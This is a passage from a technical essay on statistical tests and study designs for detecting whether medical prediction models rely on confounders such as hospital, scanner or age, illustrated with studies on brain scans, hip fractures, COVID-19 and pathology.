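Shah and Peters propose another approach, the generalised covariance measure. For a partial confounder test, the auditor would use one regression to predict Ŷ from Y and another to predict C from Y, then check whether their residuals are correlated. Both regressions can be flexible, but they must estimate the averages of Ŷ and C given Y well enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. The measure can miss a dependence that leaves the residuals uncorrelated.

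A third possibility is to model only the distribution of the confounder given the label. For example, an auditor who knows how age is distributed among people with each test score can simulate data in which the null hypothesis is true. This requires no assumption about the predictions, which is convenient because a large network's outputs can have almost any distribution.

### Weighted permutations

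Candès and colleagues' conditional randomisation test draws a new confounder value for each person from the confounder's distribution given that person's label. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a test that instead rearranges the values already in the data, favouring arrangements that are plausible given the labels.

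Let q(c | y) be the estimated probability, or density, of confounder value c among people with label y. The test should draw each arrangement with a probability proportional to the product of q over everyone in the sample. Drawing whole arrangements at random and accepting the plausible ones would take far too long, since almost none would be plausible. Berrett and colleagues build them up from small swaps:

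1. Divide the people into random pairs.
2. For each pair i and j, decide at random whether to swap their confounder values. The odds of a swap are

   q(cⱼ | yᵢ) × q(cᵢ | yⱼ) / [q(cᵢ | yᵢ) × q(cⱼ | yⱼ)].

3. Repeat with new pairs. Berrett and colleagues used 50 rounds.
4. Make m rearranged copies in this way, compute the test statistic for each, and calculate the p-value with the usual formula, (1 + b)/(1 + m).

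Suppose the label is a cognitive test score and the confounder is age. The mean age is 70 among people who scored 22 and 60 among those who scored 28, and ages in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The test may swap the ages of a 74-year-old who scored 22 and a 62-year-old who scored 28. Because the distributions are normal with equal spread, the log odds of a swap are minus the difference in ages times the difference in means, divided by the variance, or −(12 × 10)/100 = −1.2. The odds are 0.30, so the probability of a swap is 23%. If the 62-year-old had been the one with the low score, the swap would have made the ages fit the scores better, and its probability would have been 77%. For two people with the same score, the odds are 1, so the probability is 50%, much as in a shuffle within levels of the label.

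After enough rounds, each copy has about the same relationship between age and score as the original data, but no relationship between age and the predictions beyond what the score explains. Too few rounds would leave the copies too similar to the original, which would reduce power but not cause false positives. This is because the method first runs 50 rounds to reach a central arrangement, then starts every copy from there. The original and the copies are therefore all the same number of rounds from the central arrangement, which makes them exchangeable under the null hypothesis.

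All of this assumes that q is correct. When it is not, Berrett and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate exceeds the cut-off by at most the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of the whole set of confounder values. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It tends to grow with the sample here, so an approximation that is harmless for 200 people may cause false positives for 20,000. In simulations with a misspecified q, the permutation test had fewer false positives than the randomisation test but slightly less power.

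The auditor does not need predictions to estimate q, so they can use records from people the model never scored. If the form of q is right and it has k unknown parameters, the auditor should estimate it from many more than n × k such people. Berrett and colleagues used this approach on data from a bicycle-hire scheme to test whether the duration of a ride depended on the type of customer once the route and time of day were known. They estimated the distribution of durations from 149,912 rides in September and November 2011, then tested 7,346 rides from October. Duration depended on whether the rider was a member or a casual customer (p = 0.001), but there was no clear evidence that it depended on the date (p = 0.11) or the day of the week (p = 0.20).

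Estimating q from the same data used for the test is more convenient, but their theory does not cover it. In their simulations, this made the test slightly too conservative in small samples.

### Spisak's tests on simulated predictions

Spisak adapted the conditional permutation test to trained models. For a numerical confounder, the partial confounder test fits a smooth curve of C against Y and assumes that C is normally distributed around the curve with constant spread. For a categorical confounder, such as the hospital, it estimates the probability of each category with a logistic regression. In both cases, the test then draws weighted permutations of C and compares the R² between Ŷ and C with the R² between Ŷ and each permuted copy of C. The full confounder test works the same way, but with a model of Y given C. Neither test requires retraining the model. Spisak's published formula for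 the p-value omits the usual addition of one to the numerator and denominator, but with 1,000 permutations this raises the false-positive rate only from 5% to about 5.1%.

Spisak checked the partial test on simulated labels, confounders and predictions. When the confounder had no influence of its own, the false-positive rate stayed near 5%, even with curved relationships or moderately skewed distributions. It was too high only for an extremely skewed distribution. Partial Spearman correlation, a common rank-based alternative, gave too many false positives after even slight departures from normality or linearity. The linear version of the conditional permutation test also failed when the relationship was curved.

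The next table gives the power at a cut-off of 0.05. The ranges cover different strengths of association between the label and the other two variables.

| People in the test | Variance in predictions explained by the confounder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 4% | 94–100% |
| 500 | about 4% | 84–100% |
| 100 | about 12% | 75–98% |
| 50 | about 12% | at least 50% |

An audit with 1,000 cases should therefore detect fairly small biases of this kind. But in all these simulations, the confounder simply raised or lowered the predictions. If a model raised women's scores at Hospital A and lowered men's scores there by the same amount, the averages might not change, and R² could miss the effect.

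### Brain scans, intelligence and autism

Spisak then tested models trained on functional brain connectivity, which measures how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. The first model predicted fluid intelligence, or reasoning ability, in 999 healthy adults from the Human Connectome Project. Its predictions had an R² of 0.095 with the true scores. In the partial test, the predictions also depended on participants' age group and on when in the project they were scanned (both P < 0.0001).

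The predictions were related to the scan's timing much more strongly than the true scores could explain. The true scores had an R² of 0.032 with timing and 0.095 with the predictions. If the predictions were related to timing only through the true scores, and the relationships were linear, the R² between predictions and timing would be about 0.095 × 0.032 = 0.003, but it was 0.071.

Spisak tried removing the confounders with feature regression and with ComBat. Feature regression subtracts from each brain measurement the value that a linear regression on the confounder predicts. ComBat is a harmonisation method designed to remove differences between batches of data. After either method, the partial test no longer detected a dependence on age or timing, and the models predicted intelligence slightly better.

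The second model distinguished 402 autistic people from 464 controls using scans from many centres. Without harmonisation, its AUC was 0.71, and its predictions depended on both the centre and how much people moved in the scanner (both P < 0.0001). Spisak warns that, depending on its calibration, such a model might classify everyone from one centre as not autistic. Harmonising the data with ComBat raised the AUC to 0.75 but did not fully remove the dependence on the centre (P = 0.009). An auditor who assumed that harmonisation had worked would have missed the remaining bias, although the test does not show whether it is large enough to matter.

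Feature regression also gave an AUC of 0.75, and its P-value for the centre was 1.0. A P-value that high is strange, although Spisak counts it as a success. The perfect disease reader's P-value was that high because of ties, which are unlikely here. Here it means that practically every permuted set of centres was more strongly associated with the predictions than the real set was. The regression had probably removed all average differences between centres, including those a good autism detector should show because the centres had different proportions of autistic participants. The test detects only associations that are too strong, so it cannot reveal this kind of overcorrection.

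### Partly driven, fully driven

*Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* (Raimondo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent application of both tests. It used 4,677 brain measurements from 28,088 UK Biobank participants to predict seven self-reported sleep traits, such as insomnia, snoring and daytime napping. The models predicted poorly, with balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.59, where 0.50 is chance.

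According to the partial confounder test, age and sex partly drove the best models for every trait except chronotype (being a morning or evening person) (P < 0.001). According to the full confounder test, age and sex did not fully drive any of the best models (P ≤ 0.001). Someone who read only the second result might conclude that the brain scans contributed something useful.

Raimondo and colleagues also trained models on age and sex alone, and these did about as well as the brain models on most traits. The brain models were better for sleep duration and worse for napping and for how easily people got up in the morning. The researchers concluded that they had no strong evidence that the scans could predict sleep independently of age, sex and other non-imaging variables.

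These results are compatible because, with so many people, the full test can detect a contribution far too small to improve the predictions noticeably. The small P-values may also have other causes, such as a further confounder in the scans or an imperfect model of how each trait varies with age and sex. The comparison with age and sex alone was more informative because it showed how large the benefit was.

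Both tests need predictions for people the model was not trained on, because overfitting can hide even severe confounding. If a model has memorised its training labels, Ŷ equals Y for everyone in the training set. On those people it passes the partial test, because Ŷ cannot vary once Y is fixed, and the full test, because Ŷ matches Y at every level of the confounder. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* applied both tests with the volume inside the skull as the confounder, and describes the model as "trained and tested on the entire sample". If the same people were used for both training and testing, its confounder tests would have this problem.

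### Five patterns in the Parkinson's data

An auditor can learn more by testing several relationships together. In their 2019 study of phone-based Parkinson's tests, Chaibub Neto and colleagues used causal diagrams to work out which of five relationships should disappear under different conditions. They proposed this approach to replace their earlier measure, which used restricted permutation and was biased.

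| Relationship | Confounded model with some real signal | Model with only the confounder | After successful removal from the features | After successful balancing of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ŷ and Y | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Ŷ and C | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| C and Y | Present | Present | Present | Absent |
| Ŷ and Y, given C | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
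| Ŷ and C, given Y | Present | Present | Absent | Present |

They applied the scheme to walking data from 796 people with Parkinson's disease and 3,148 people without it, with age as the confounder. They trained random forests on 30 different splits of the data and tested each relationship with rank correlations. When they found no association this way, they also used distance correlation, which can detect associations that neither rise nor fall steadily.

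Without any adjustment, all five relationships were present, as expected for a confounded model with some real signal. Matching people on age gave the pattern for balanced data. Weighting people to balance the ages seemed to work when judged by rank correlations, but age and disease were still associated in every split when measured by distance correlation (p = 0.001). Regressing each feature on age, the equivalent of Spisak's feature regression, failed. All five relationships were still present, and the AUC was higher than with no adjustment.

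The last column of the table is easy to misread. Matching balances the data, but older people still walk differently, and the model's output may still respond to that difference. If it does, Ŷ still depends on C given Y, so a model that Chaibub Neto and colleagues would count as successfully adjusted would fail Spisak's partial test.

### When removing a confounder adds information about it

The higher AUC after regression on age came from an artefact. The four features that had been least important to the random forest became the most important. One of them could take only two values. Subtracting a linear fit on age from such a feature replaces its two values with a range of values that depend on age. The feature then has zero correlation with age, but a flexible model can still recover age from it.

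Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) studied this problem systematically in *Confound-leakage*. For example, suppose a yes/no feature, coded 1 or 0, is "yes" for 50% of patients at Hospital A and 51% at Hospital B, so it is almost useless for identifying the hospital. Regression on the hospital subtracts 0.50 from the feature at A and 0.51 at B, so the values become −0.50 and 0.50 at A, and −0.51 and 0.49 at B. The average is now zero at both hospitals, as intended, but each of the four values occurs at only one of them. A decision tree can use these tiny differences to identify the hospital every time.

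Hamdan and colleagues tested the extreme case by treating the label itself as the confounder and regressing it out of the features. The AUC of a small decision tree that predicted whether a bank's customers would open a term deposit rose from 0.75 to 0.98, even though removing everything related to the label should make prediction harder. When the researchers shuffled every feature first, so that none contained any real information, the AUC was 0.48 without the regression and 0.99 with it.

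The leak also occurred with non-binary features and in other datasets. Regressing out the label improved random forests on seven of ten benchmark datasets and decision trees on eight, while linear models got worse, as they should. Rounded numbers and skewed distributions could also cause leakage, which increased with the number of features. With artificial confounders only partly correlated with the label, random forests still improved on five of the ten datasets.

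In a clinical example, researchers used 6,016 speech features to distinguish people with ADHD from controls in a sample of 126. The AUC was 0.71 without adjustment and 0.86 after they regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score. The depression score was responsible for most of the increase. Regressing it out alone gave an AUC of 0.91, and still gave 0.84 when the researchers shuffled the features first. A clinic that adopted the apparently improved model might diagnose ADHD in people who were depressed.

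*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports that models predicted scores on a cognitive test slightly better after the researchers removed sex, age and education. The researchers inferred that leakage caused the improvement. They may be right, but better performance doesn't prove it, because removing a confounder can also reduce noise that was hiding a real signal. Noise reduction is a more likely explanation for the improvement in Spisak's intelligence models, which were linear.

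Shuffling the features before the regression helps separate these explanations. The shuffled features are a negative control, so any performance above chance must come from the removal procedure. But this control can miss some leaks. In one simulation where a confounder was the only link between feature and label, regression raised the model's R² from 0.29 to 0.42, yet performance on shuffled features stayed at chance. The leak depended on how the feature's distribution varied with the confounder, and shuffling had destroyed that relationship. The partial confounder test can serve as a second check on the final predictions.

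### A model that fails without using the hospital

The result of the partial test still doesn't establish whether a model relies on the confounder. Suppose that 80% of the diseased patients at Hospital A have severe disease, compared with 30% at Hospital B. A model gives severe cases a score of 0.9 and mild ones 0.6 at either hospital. The average score for diseased patients is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 at A, and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69 at B. With 400 diseased patients at A and 100 at B, this difference is about ten standard errors, so the test will reject the null hypothesis even though the model responds only to the disease.

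The test holds the label fixed, but the label records only whether the patient has the disease. Patients with the same label can differ in severity, which affects the scores and differs between the hospitals. If the auditor has a record of severity, they can shuffle the hospitals only among patients with the same diagnosis and severity. The difference in scores between the hospitals would then vanish, because severe cases score 0.9 at both.

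Errors in the labels can have the same effect. If Hospital B's records list more healthy people as diseased, a model that scores patients accurately will give lower scores to those labelled diseased at B, and so will fail the test. Either problem might explain part of the remaining centre effect in the autism data, since centres can differ in how severely affected their participants are and in how they diagnose autism. A small P-value in the partial test is therefore a reason to look for differences between patients with the same label before concluding that the model relies on the confounder.

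### A model that passes while using the scanner

Now suppose the disease makes lungs look brighter. On Hospital A's scanner, healthy lungs have an average brightness of 50 and diseased lungs 60. Hospital B's scanner adds 10 to every brightness value, so healthy lungs there average 60 and diseased lungs 70. A model that scored patients by raw brightness would give higher scores at B than at A to patients with the same diagnosis, so it would fail the partial test.

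A better model could recognise B's scanner from the metal token in the corner of the image and subtract 10, so that its scores reflect the true brightness of the lungs. If true brightness has the same distribution at both hospitals among patients with the same diagnosis, the scores are independent of the hospital given the label, and the model passes the test however large the sample.

Yet the model's output depends on the token. Replacing B's token with A's in an otherwise unchanged image would raise the brightness the model uses by 10 points, enough to make a typical healthy patient at B look diseased. Changing the token and the brightness offset together would have no effect, because the two changes cancel. If Hospital B bought a new scanner without the offset and its technicians kept using the old tokens, the model would still subtract 10 points, and a typical diseased patient would look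 healthy.

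## Testing within sites, on matched cases and at new sites

A model that recognises Hospital B's scanner and corrects for its brightness works well until the hospital changes its equipment. The partial confounder test cannot expose such a model on the original patients, so an auditor may need to change which patients they compare, or where the patients come from. Three designs are common, and each answers a different question:

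- Within-site testing calculates the AUC only from pairs of patients at the same site. Can the model tell diseased from healthy patients when the site gives no help?
- Matched testing selects healthy patients who resemble the diseased ones on the confounder. How well would the model do if the confounder and the disease were unrelated?
- Leave-site-out testing uses a site that supplied no training data. Does the model's performance carry over to a new place?

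### Splitting the AUC by site

An overall AUC mixes comparisons within sites with comparisons between them. To separate the two, let Pᵢ be the number of diseased patients at site i, Nⱼ the number of healthy patients at site j, and P and N the totals over all sites. Let AUCᵢⱼ be the AUC for diseased patients at site i against healthy patients at site j. Then

AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × AUCᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (Pᵢ × Nⱼ) / (P × N).

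The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of all diseased–healthy pairs that come from that combination of sites. The terms with i = j are the within-site comparisons. Every pair belongs to exactly one combination, so the average over all pairs is the weighted average over the combinations. Sudjianto and Liu (2025) give this proof in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*. They present the formula as the first formal decomposition of this kind, but a version for two groups had already appeared in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022).

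The earlier count of pairs for the hospital reader fits this formula. Pairs within a hospital carry 44% of the weight and have an AUC of 0.50. Pairs between hospitals carry the other 56% and have an average AUC of 0.86, so the overall AUC is 0.70.

With more sites, the within-site share of pairs shrinks. If 40 sites had equal numbers of patients and equal disease rates, only 2.5% of the pairs would be within a site, so the overall AUC would barely measure how well the model ranks patients who attend the same hospital. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues scored higher on the pooled data than within either hospital, so by the same formula it must have ranked patients from different hospitals better than patients from the same one.

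Something similar happens outside medicine. In *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), researchers used eye movements to predict whether people had given a correct answer about a program they had read. They then shuffled the outcomes among readers of the same program, after which eye movements should predict the outcomes only by revealing which program was read. One measure, the dispersion of the eye movements, still had an average pooled AUC of 0.71.

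An auditor with many sites needs a way to combine the within-site AUCs. Weighting each AUC by its number of pairs follows the formula but lets the largest sites dominate. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) instead used a random-effects average, which accounts for both the sampling error in each cohort and the real variation between cohorts. It estimated the sampling error by resampling the patients in each cohort 2,000 times, discarding any sample in which all patients had the same outcome because the AUC is then undefined.

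### Three models under three designs

The two-hospital example shows how much results can differ between the designs. The matched test uses all 500 diseased patients, plus 400 of the 600 healthy patients at Hospital A and 100 of the 900 at Hospital B, so that each hospital has equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients. The new site is a hypothetical Hospital C, which leaves the same trace in all of its images.

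| Model | Overall AUC | Within-site AUC | Matched AUC | AUC at Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital reader | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Combined reader | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Perfect disease reader | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three designs reveal the hospital reader's reliance on the hospital. The combined reader, which ranks by hospital first and by disease second, still gets a perfect within-site score. Within-site testing removes the advantage that the model gets from the site, but also hides the errors that the site causes. The matched set still contains pairs from different hospitals. In 16% of its pairs, the diseased patient is at B and the healthy one is at A, and the combined reader ranks all of these pairs incorrectly.

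The combined reader also looks perfect at Hospital C, because a trace shared by every image cannot change the ranking. But it can change the scores, and if the model gives everyone at C a high score, a cut-off chosen at A and B could flag every patient there. An auditor who tests at a single new site should therefore check the share of patients the model flags as well as the AUC.

Real models are rarely this tidy, and a matched AUC below the within-site AUC can also come from differences in severity between the hospitals.

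### Hip fractures and hospital routines

Matching had a large effect in an early study of hip fractures. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai, and 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. From the images, they could predict all 19 other variables better than chance, including the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79). Most of these variables were associated with fracture. A model that used only hospital variables, without the image, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model.

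To find out what the image model was using, the researchers built smaller test sets. Each set kept all 207 test images with a fracture and paired each one with the most similar remaining image without a fracture. They matched the images on more variables in each successive set.

| Test set | Images | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Random subsample | 416 | 0.77 |
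| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including weight for height, pain and recent falls | 416 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

The random subsample has the same mixture of fractures and non-fractures as the matched sets, so it shows that the smaller size and the higher fracture rate did not lower the AUC by themselves. A short list of matching variables can mislead, because a team that had matched only on age and sex might have concluded that the model was sound.

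With full matching, the 95% confidence interval was 0.46 to 0.58. This is probably somewhat too narrow, because the 411 images came from only 186 patients and images of the same person are not independent, but the model still clearly did much worse than before. The researchers concluded that it had predicted fractures from the associated variables instead of detecting the fractures themselves.

I find that conclusion convincing for this model, partly because of how the researchers built it. They took a network that others had trained on everyday photographs, reduced its description of each X-ray to ten numbers, and fitted a logistic regression to those numbers. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten. A classifier with such inputs had little chance of learning what a fracture looks like, so the result is weaker evidence about networks trained from start to finish on X-rays.

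The researchers repeated the matching on test results from an Australian hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99, which shows that matching does not lower every model's AUC. Gale's team had more training images and a higher fracture rate, and their system first cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and kept it at a higher resolution. The researchers had fewer variables to match on, however, so some confounding could remain.

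Matching discarded more than 96% of the images without a fracture, which made the estimates much less precise. It also changed the population. The average age rose from 61 to 74, and the hospital had handled the remaining patients without a fracture much like those with one. Detecting fractures is harder among these patients than across the whole hospital. That task may be closer to what a radiologist wants from the model, but an AUC from the matched set does not predict the AUC in ordinary use.

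### COVID-19 in the voice

What researchers match on determines whether a matched AUC is the right measure. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported that software could detect COVID-19 from sounds such as coughs, and 44 of them reported performance figures above 0.90. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of detection on recordings from 67,842 people in the UK with laboratory test results, 23,514 of them positive. Their best network had an AUC of 0.846 on recordings of a spoken sentence when the data were split randomly into training and test sets.

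Many participants came from the national testing service, where most people got a test because they had symptoms. Others came from a survey that tested people at random. Recruiting this way exaggerated the correlation between symptoms and infection, which was 0.66 in a sample recruited by symptoms, compared with 0.15 in a general population in which 2% of people are infected. A network that could detect a sore throat from audio would therefore do much better in the study than in the general population.

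The researchers had fixed their analysis plan in advance. For the matched test set, they grouped people who had the same recruitment channel, ten-year age band, gender and answers to six yes-or-no questions about symptoms and asthma. They took equal numbers of infected and uninfected people from each group, 907 of each in total. The AUC fell to 0.619, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.594 to 0.644. It was similarly low across the separate groups, so there was no subgroup in which the network worked well. A later matched sample gave 0.621.

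The network may have relied on audible symptoms because they were the easiest cue, and missed a subtler sign of infection. The researchers checked this by training on matched data too, but the AUC on the matched test set rose only to 0.635. The matched training set was much smaller, with 5,198 people, so this result does not rule out a faint sign that a larger set would reveal.

Unlike the hospital in the earlier examples, symptoms can be caused by the disease, since COVID-19 produces coughs and sore throats. A network that detects a cough is therefore using a real effect of the disease. Matching on symptoms removes this effect together with the bias from recruitment, so 0.62 measures what a recording reveals beyond a short questionnaire. It underestimates how well the network would detect infection in the public. When the researchers resampled their test data to resemble the general population,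 with symptoms in 20% of uninfected people, the network's AUC was 0.733. A simple model based on reported symptoms and demographic details did better, at 0.757, and combining the two gave 0.787. The recordings added a little, but the combination was not always the more useful test, depending on how much harm wrong results would do.

Even the AUC of 0.62 may not come from the infection. Infected people might, for example, record themselves in different surroundings or leave out some of their symptoms. As an exploratory check, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's sound features with those of the most similar uninfected person. The replacements are in effect a negative-control input, since features from uninfected people can't contain any trace of the virus. The AUC of a simpler classifier fell from 0.60 to 0.55. Coppock and colleagues interpret the remaining performance above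 chance as a sign of unmeasured confounding, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

### When each hospital supplies only one answer

Within-site and matched tests need sites that have both diseased and healthy patients. Suppose all the diseased patients came from A and all the healthy ones from B. Every pair would be a between-site pair, and the hospital reader would have an AUC of 1.00, the same as the perfect disease reader. No calculation from the labels, the hospitals and these scores could show which model relied on the lungs.

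Several early COVID-19 models had training data like this. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this with 408 positive chest X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific publications and other online sources, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Their networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first collection.

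A model's AUC can drop at a new site because the patients there are harder to diagnose, so a drop alone does not prove that the model used a shortcut. Suppose a model responds only to signs of disease, and ranks severe cases above healthy patients 95% of the time and mild cases above them 70% of the time. If 80% of the diseased patients at the old hospital have severe disease and the rest have mild disease, the AUC there is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. If 30% of the diseased patients at a new hospital have severe disease, the AUC there is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70 ≈ 0.78.

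DeGrave and colleagues tested this explanation by counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained. Without this restriction, the Spanish positives might include patients with normal-looking lungs, because the labels came from laboratory tests, whereas images chosen for publication probably show clear disease. The gap also remained with simpler networks, which rules out excess complexity as the main cause.

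Another way to separate the explanations is to compare two models at the same new sites, so that both are tested on the same patients and equipment. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) compares a network trained on COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, with one trained on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and months.

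| Training data | Internal test | University of Wisconsin | BIMCV (Spain) | MIDRC (several US institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The Henry Ford network did as well on the outside patients as it had on its internal test, so those patients cannot have been impossibly hard to diagnose. Choosing between the networks by their internal scores would have meant picking the one that did worse on outside patients. The researchers also found a likely cause by training networks on X-rays of healthy people to recognise only artificial changes in sharpness or contrast. These networks separated positive from negative images with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.81 in COVIDx, but only 0.45 to 0.56 in the three outside collections. A network trained on COVIDx could therefore have used differences in sharpness and contrast, although this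 does not show how much of the 1.00 they explain.

The earlier experiment by Zech and colleagues had the same strength, because they tested all their networks on the same Indiana images.

### Shortcuts that travel

Steady performance at a new site is reassuring only if the shortcut is absent there, and hospitals share many practices. For example, if staff everywhere X-ray the sickest patients from front to back and the others from back to front, a network that relies on the direction of the beam could do equally well at every hospital. The Henry Ford results are good evidence against a shortcut peculiar to those hospitals, but they don't rule out one that all four collections share.

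DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. If either was linked to COVID-19 in both the training and external data, it could have raised the external score. The Spanish images used for the external test also came from separate repositories for positive and negative cases, so that test was confounded too.

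The researchers had more direct evidence that the network used the patient's position. In both collections, the shoulders tended to sit higher in positive images than in negative ones. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold, far more than when they moved other patches of the same size there (p = 0.005). The network was therefore using a cue that would also improve its score on an external test.

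They did the same with the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, which differed in style between the sources. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image cut the odds of COVID-19 for the positive image by a factor of about 280, and raised the odds for the negative one by even more. These effects are large, but each comes from one or two images. The researchers concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. That is plausible, because half of the performance was lost at new hospitals and some of the rest depended on positioning, but they did not measure how much of the remainder came from shared cues.

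### Medical centres in pathology models

The same questions arise for much larger models. Pathologists diagnose cancer from stained slices of tissue, and hospitals increasingly scan the slides. A pathology foundation model is a network trained on huge numbers of these images to turn each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers then train small classifiers on the embeddings to recognise, for instance, a type of cancer. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), centres differ in their staining, scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols, and all of these differences can affect the images.

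Embeddings from pathology models almost certainly reveal which medical centre an image came from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) used ten models to compute embeddings of 2,000 small image patches from five centres and five types of cancer. For Phikon-v2, the most extreme case, a logistic regression identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the type of cancer with 83%. Each slide supplied ten patches, so if patches from the same slide were in both the training and test data, part of the accuracy for both may come from recognising the slide.

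De Jong and colleagues used data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each site code in the collection stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A researcher who treats the codes as sites will therefore find only one type of cancer at each, which makes within-site comparison impossible. De Jong and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping the data by institution.

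To find out whether predictions use the centre, they examined the mistakes of a nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier gives each patch the most common cancer type among the patches with the most similar embeddings. They looked at breast and colon cancer, for which they had slides from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer should have come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, the figure was above 95% for the closest neighbours. Similarity between patches from the same slide cannot explain this, because a neighbour with the wrong cancer type must come from a different slide.

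This is good evidence that the centre affected the predictions, but it concerns only the mistakes of one simple kind of classifier. A classifier that learns which of the numbers matter might ignore those that carry information about the centre. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that do learn this in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*. When they associated tumour tissue with one centre in training and reversed the association in the test, AUCs fell to nearly zero for the pathology models they compared, so the classifiers were relying almost completely on the centre. The association was extreme, and a weaker one would lower the AUCs less.

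In a leave-site-out test, they also found that classifiers separating tumour from normal tissue did worse on a centre absent from training than on a random split of patches from all the centres. Part of this gap may be unrelated to the centres, because a random split of patches puts pieces of the same slide into both training and test data, and the two datasets had only 56 and 30 slides. A fairer comparison would be between performance on whole held-out slides from the training centres and performance on whole slides from a new centre.

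Most recent work uses the PathoROB benchmark, which covers 28 biological classes from 34 centres. For each image, it counts how many of the most similar embeddings have the same class but a different centre (SO) and how many have a different class but the same centre (OS). The robustness index is SO / (SO + OS), so 1 means that similarity depends on biology and 0 means that it depends on the centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports the first results, in which 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and correcting both the stains and the embeddings did not eliminate the drops in performance across centres.

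The index can improve a great deal with little effect on accuracy. The 2026 work on contrastive fine-tuning trained seven models to give similar embeddings to the same tissue under different stains and scanners. Their index scores rose from 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91, though these scores are probably slightly too high because the work also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. The average accuracy of nearest-neighbour classification on the benchmark changed by at most 0.005. A low index therefore shows that the centre affects the embeddings, but not that a classifier built on them will make many mistakes.

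Tests at new centres seldom show which difference between the centres affects a model's performance. For example, *Conserved Immune Topology Improves Pathology Foundation Model Generalization for Cross-Cancer MSI-H Prediction* (2026) trained models to predict a genetic feature of colorectal tumours and tested them on slides from another source. The patients, scanners and protocols all changed at once, so a drop in performance could have come from any of them.

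Scanning the same slides on several machines isolates the effect of the scanner. The contrastive fine-tuning paper cites a controlled study that did this. The study found that AUCs stayed largely stable, but the models' calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual ones) shifted with the scanner. If a hospital replaced its scanner, a fixed cut-off could therefore send a different number of patients for further tests, even though the AUC had hardly changed.

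## Checking the tests on confounders planted on purpose

Researchers who scan the same slides on several machines know exactly what differs between the images. An auditor can go further by training a model to rely on a confounder and checking whether the audit detects that reliance. This is a positive control. Similarly, when a new drug appears not to kill bacteria, a biologist can test an established drug on them. If that drug doesn't kill them either, the experiment was faulty.

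A null result means little without a positive control. Suppose that half of all diagnostic models rely on the hospital, and that an audit wrongly flags 5% of the models that don't. If the audit catches only 20% of the models that rely on the hospital, a model that passes still has a 46% chance of relying on it. If the audit catches 95% of them, that chance falls to 5%.

*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) reports a null result of this kind. A classifier could detect an artefact in synthetic training data for language models, but the researchers found no measurable difference in shortcut reliance. How strongly this result counts against reliance on the artefact depends on how small a difference the measurement could detect.

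### Building a case with a known answer

The general design works like this:

1. Select or alter the training data so that the confounder goes with the label, and train an "exposed" model on them.
2. Train a control model in the same way on data without the association.
3. Test both models with the association as it was in training (aligned), absent (independent) and reversed. Ideally, use the same test cases each time and change only their weights.

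The exposed model's drop in AUC from aligned to reversed, minus the control's drop, measures the reliance that came from the association. In the example, the disease rates at hospitals A and B would be 40% and 10% when aligned, 25% at both when independent, and 10% and 40% when reversed.

| Model | Aligned | Independent | Reversed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital reader | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
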